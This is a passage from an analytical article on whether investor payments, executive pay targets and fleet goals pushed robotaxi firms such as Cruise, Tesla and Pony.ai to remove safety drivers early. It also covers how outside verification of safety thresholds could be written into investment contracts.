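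Saving on wages is a reason for a company to remove its drivers eventually, but hardly any reason to hurry the first launch. Cruise's first paid driverless service had up to 30 cars for eight hours a night. At $20.40 an hour, drivers for those cars would have cost about $1.8 million a year. A six-month delay would have cost about $900,000 in wages, less than 0.1% of the payment SoftBank had promised. At the same hourly wage, drivers for 4,000 cars that each work 16 hours a day would cost almost $480 million a year. The financial pressure on a first launch comes mainly from what investors expect the fleet to become.

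### Targets since 2025

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Elon Musk whose goals include one million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla can hardly reach that number with an observer in every car. But removing the observers from a few Austin cars in January 2026 brought Musk almost no closer to the goal, since Tesla's Texas fleet had only 42 vehicles that May. A fatal crash could have set him back years. His public promise to remove the observers by the end of 2025 probably put more immediate pressure on him.

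Uber has committed about $500 million to each of its partners Lucid and Nuro, but the three companies postponed their public launch. The postponement suggests that the investment did not determine the launch date. It is weaker evidence that safety results determined the date, because Nuro attributed the delay to product refinements and the final permits.

Listed Chinese companies also announce targets to investors. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that it planned to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Such a target gives managers a reason to take staff out of the cars, since staffing a fleet of that size would require thousands of people. But when regulators stopped issuing licences after Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan, companies could not add cars for several months.

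### Motive and proof

A financial motive does not prove that a company lowered its safety threshold. Cruise stood to receive $1.35 billion by declaring its cars ready, but outsiders can't tell whether the money changed its decision without seeing its threshold and test results. The closest public example of a lowered threshold comes from unnamed sources, who reported that TuSimple launched before finishing its planned practice runs.

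Secrecy also makes it hard for a careful company to defend itself. If Cruise missed a fixed limit in July 2019 and met it in November 2021, publishing both results would be strong evidence that it had waited for the technology. Without those results, the delay could also mean that Cruise eased its standard until it could meet it.

Investors could reduce this problem when they write the contract. SoftBank and Cruise could have agreed in 2018 on a maximum rate of real and simulated collisions in supervised driving, and had an outside engineer confirm that Cruise was within it before SoftBank paid anything. Cruise would still have wanted the payment, but it could not have decided for itself what "ready" meant.
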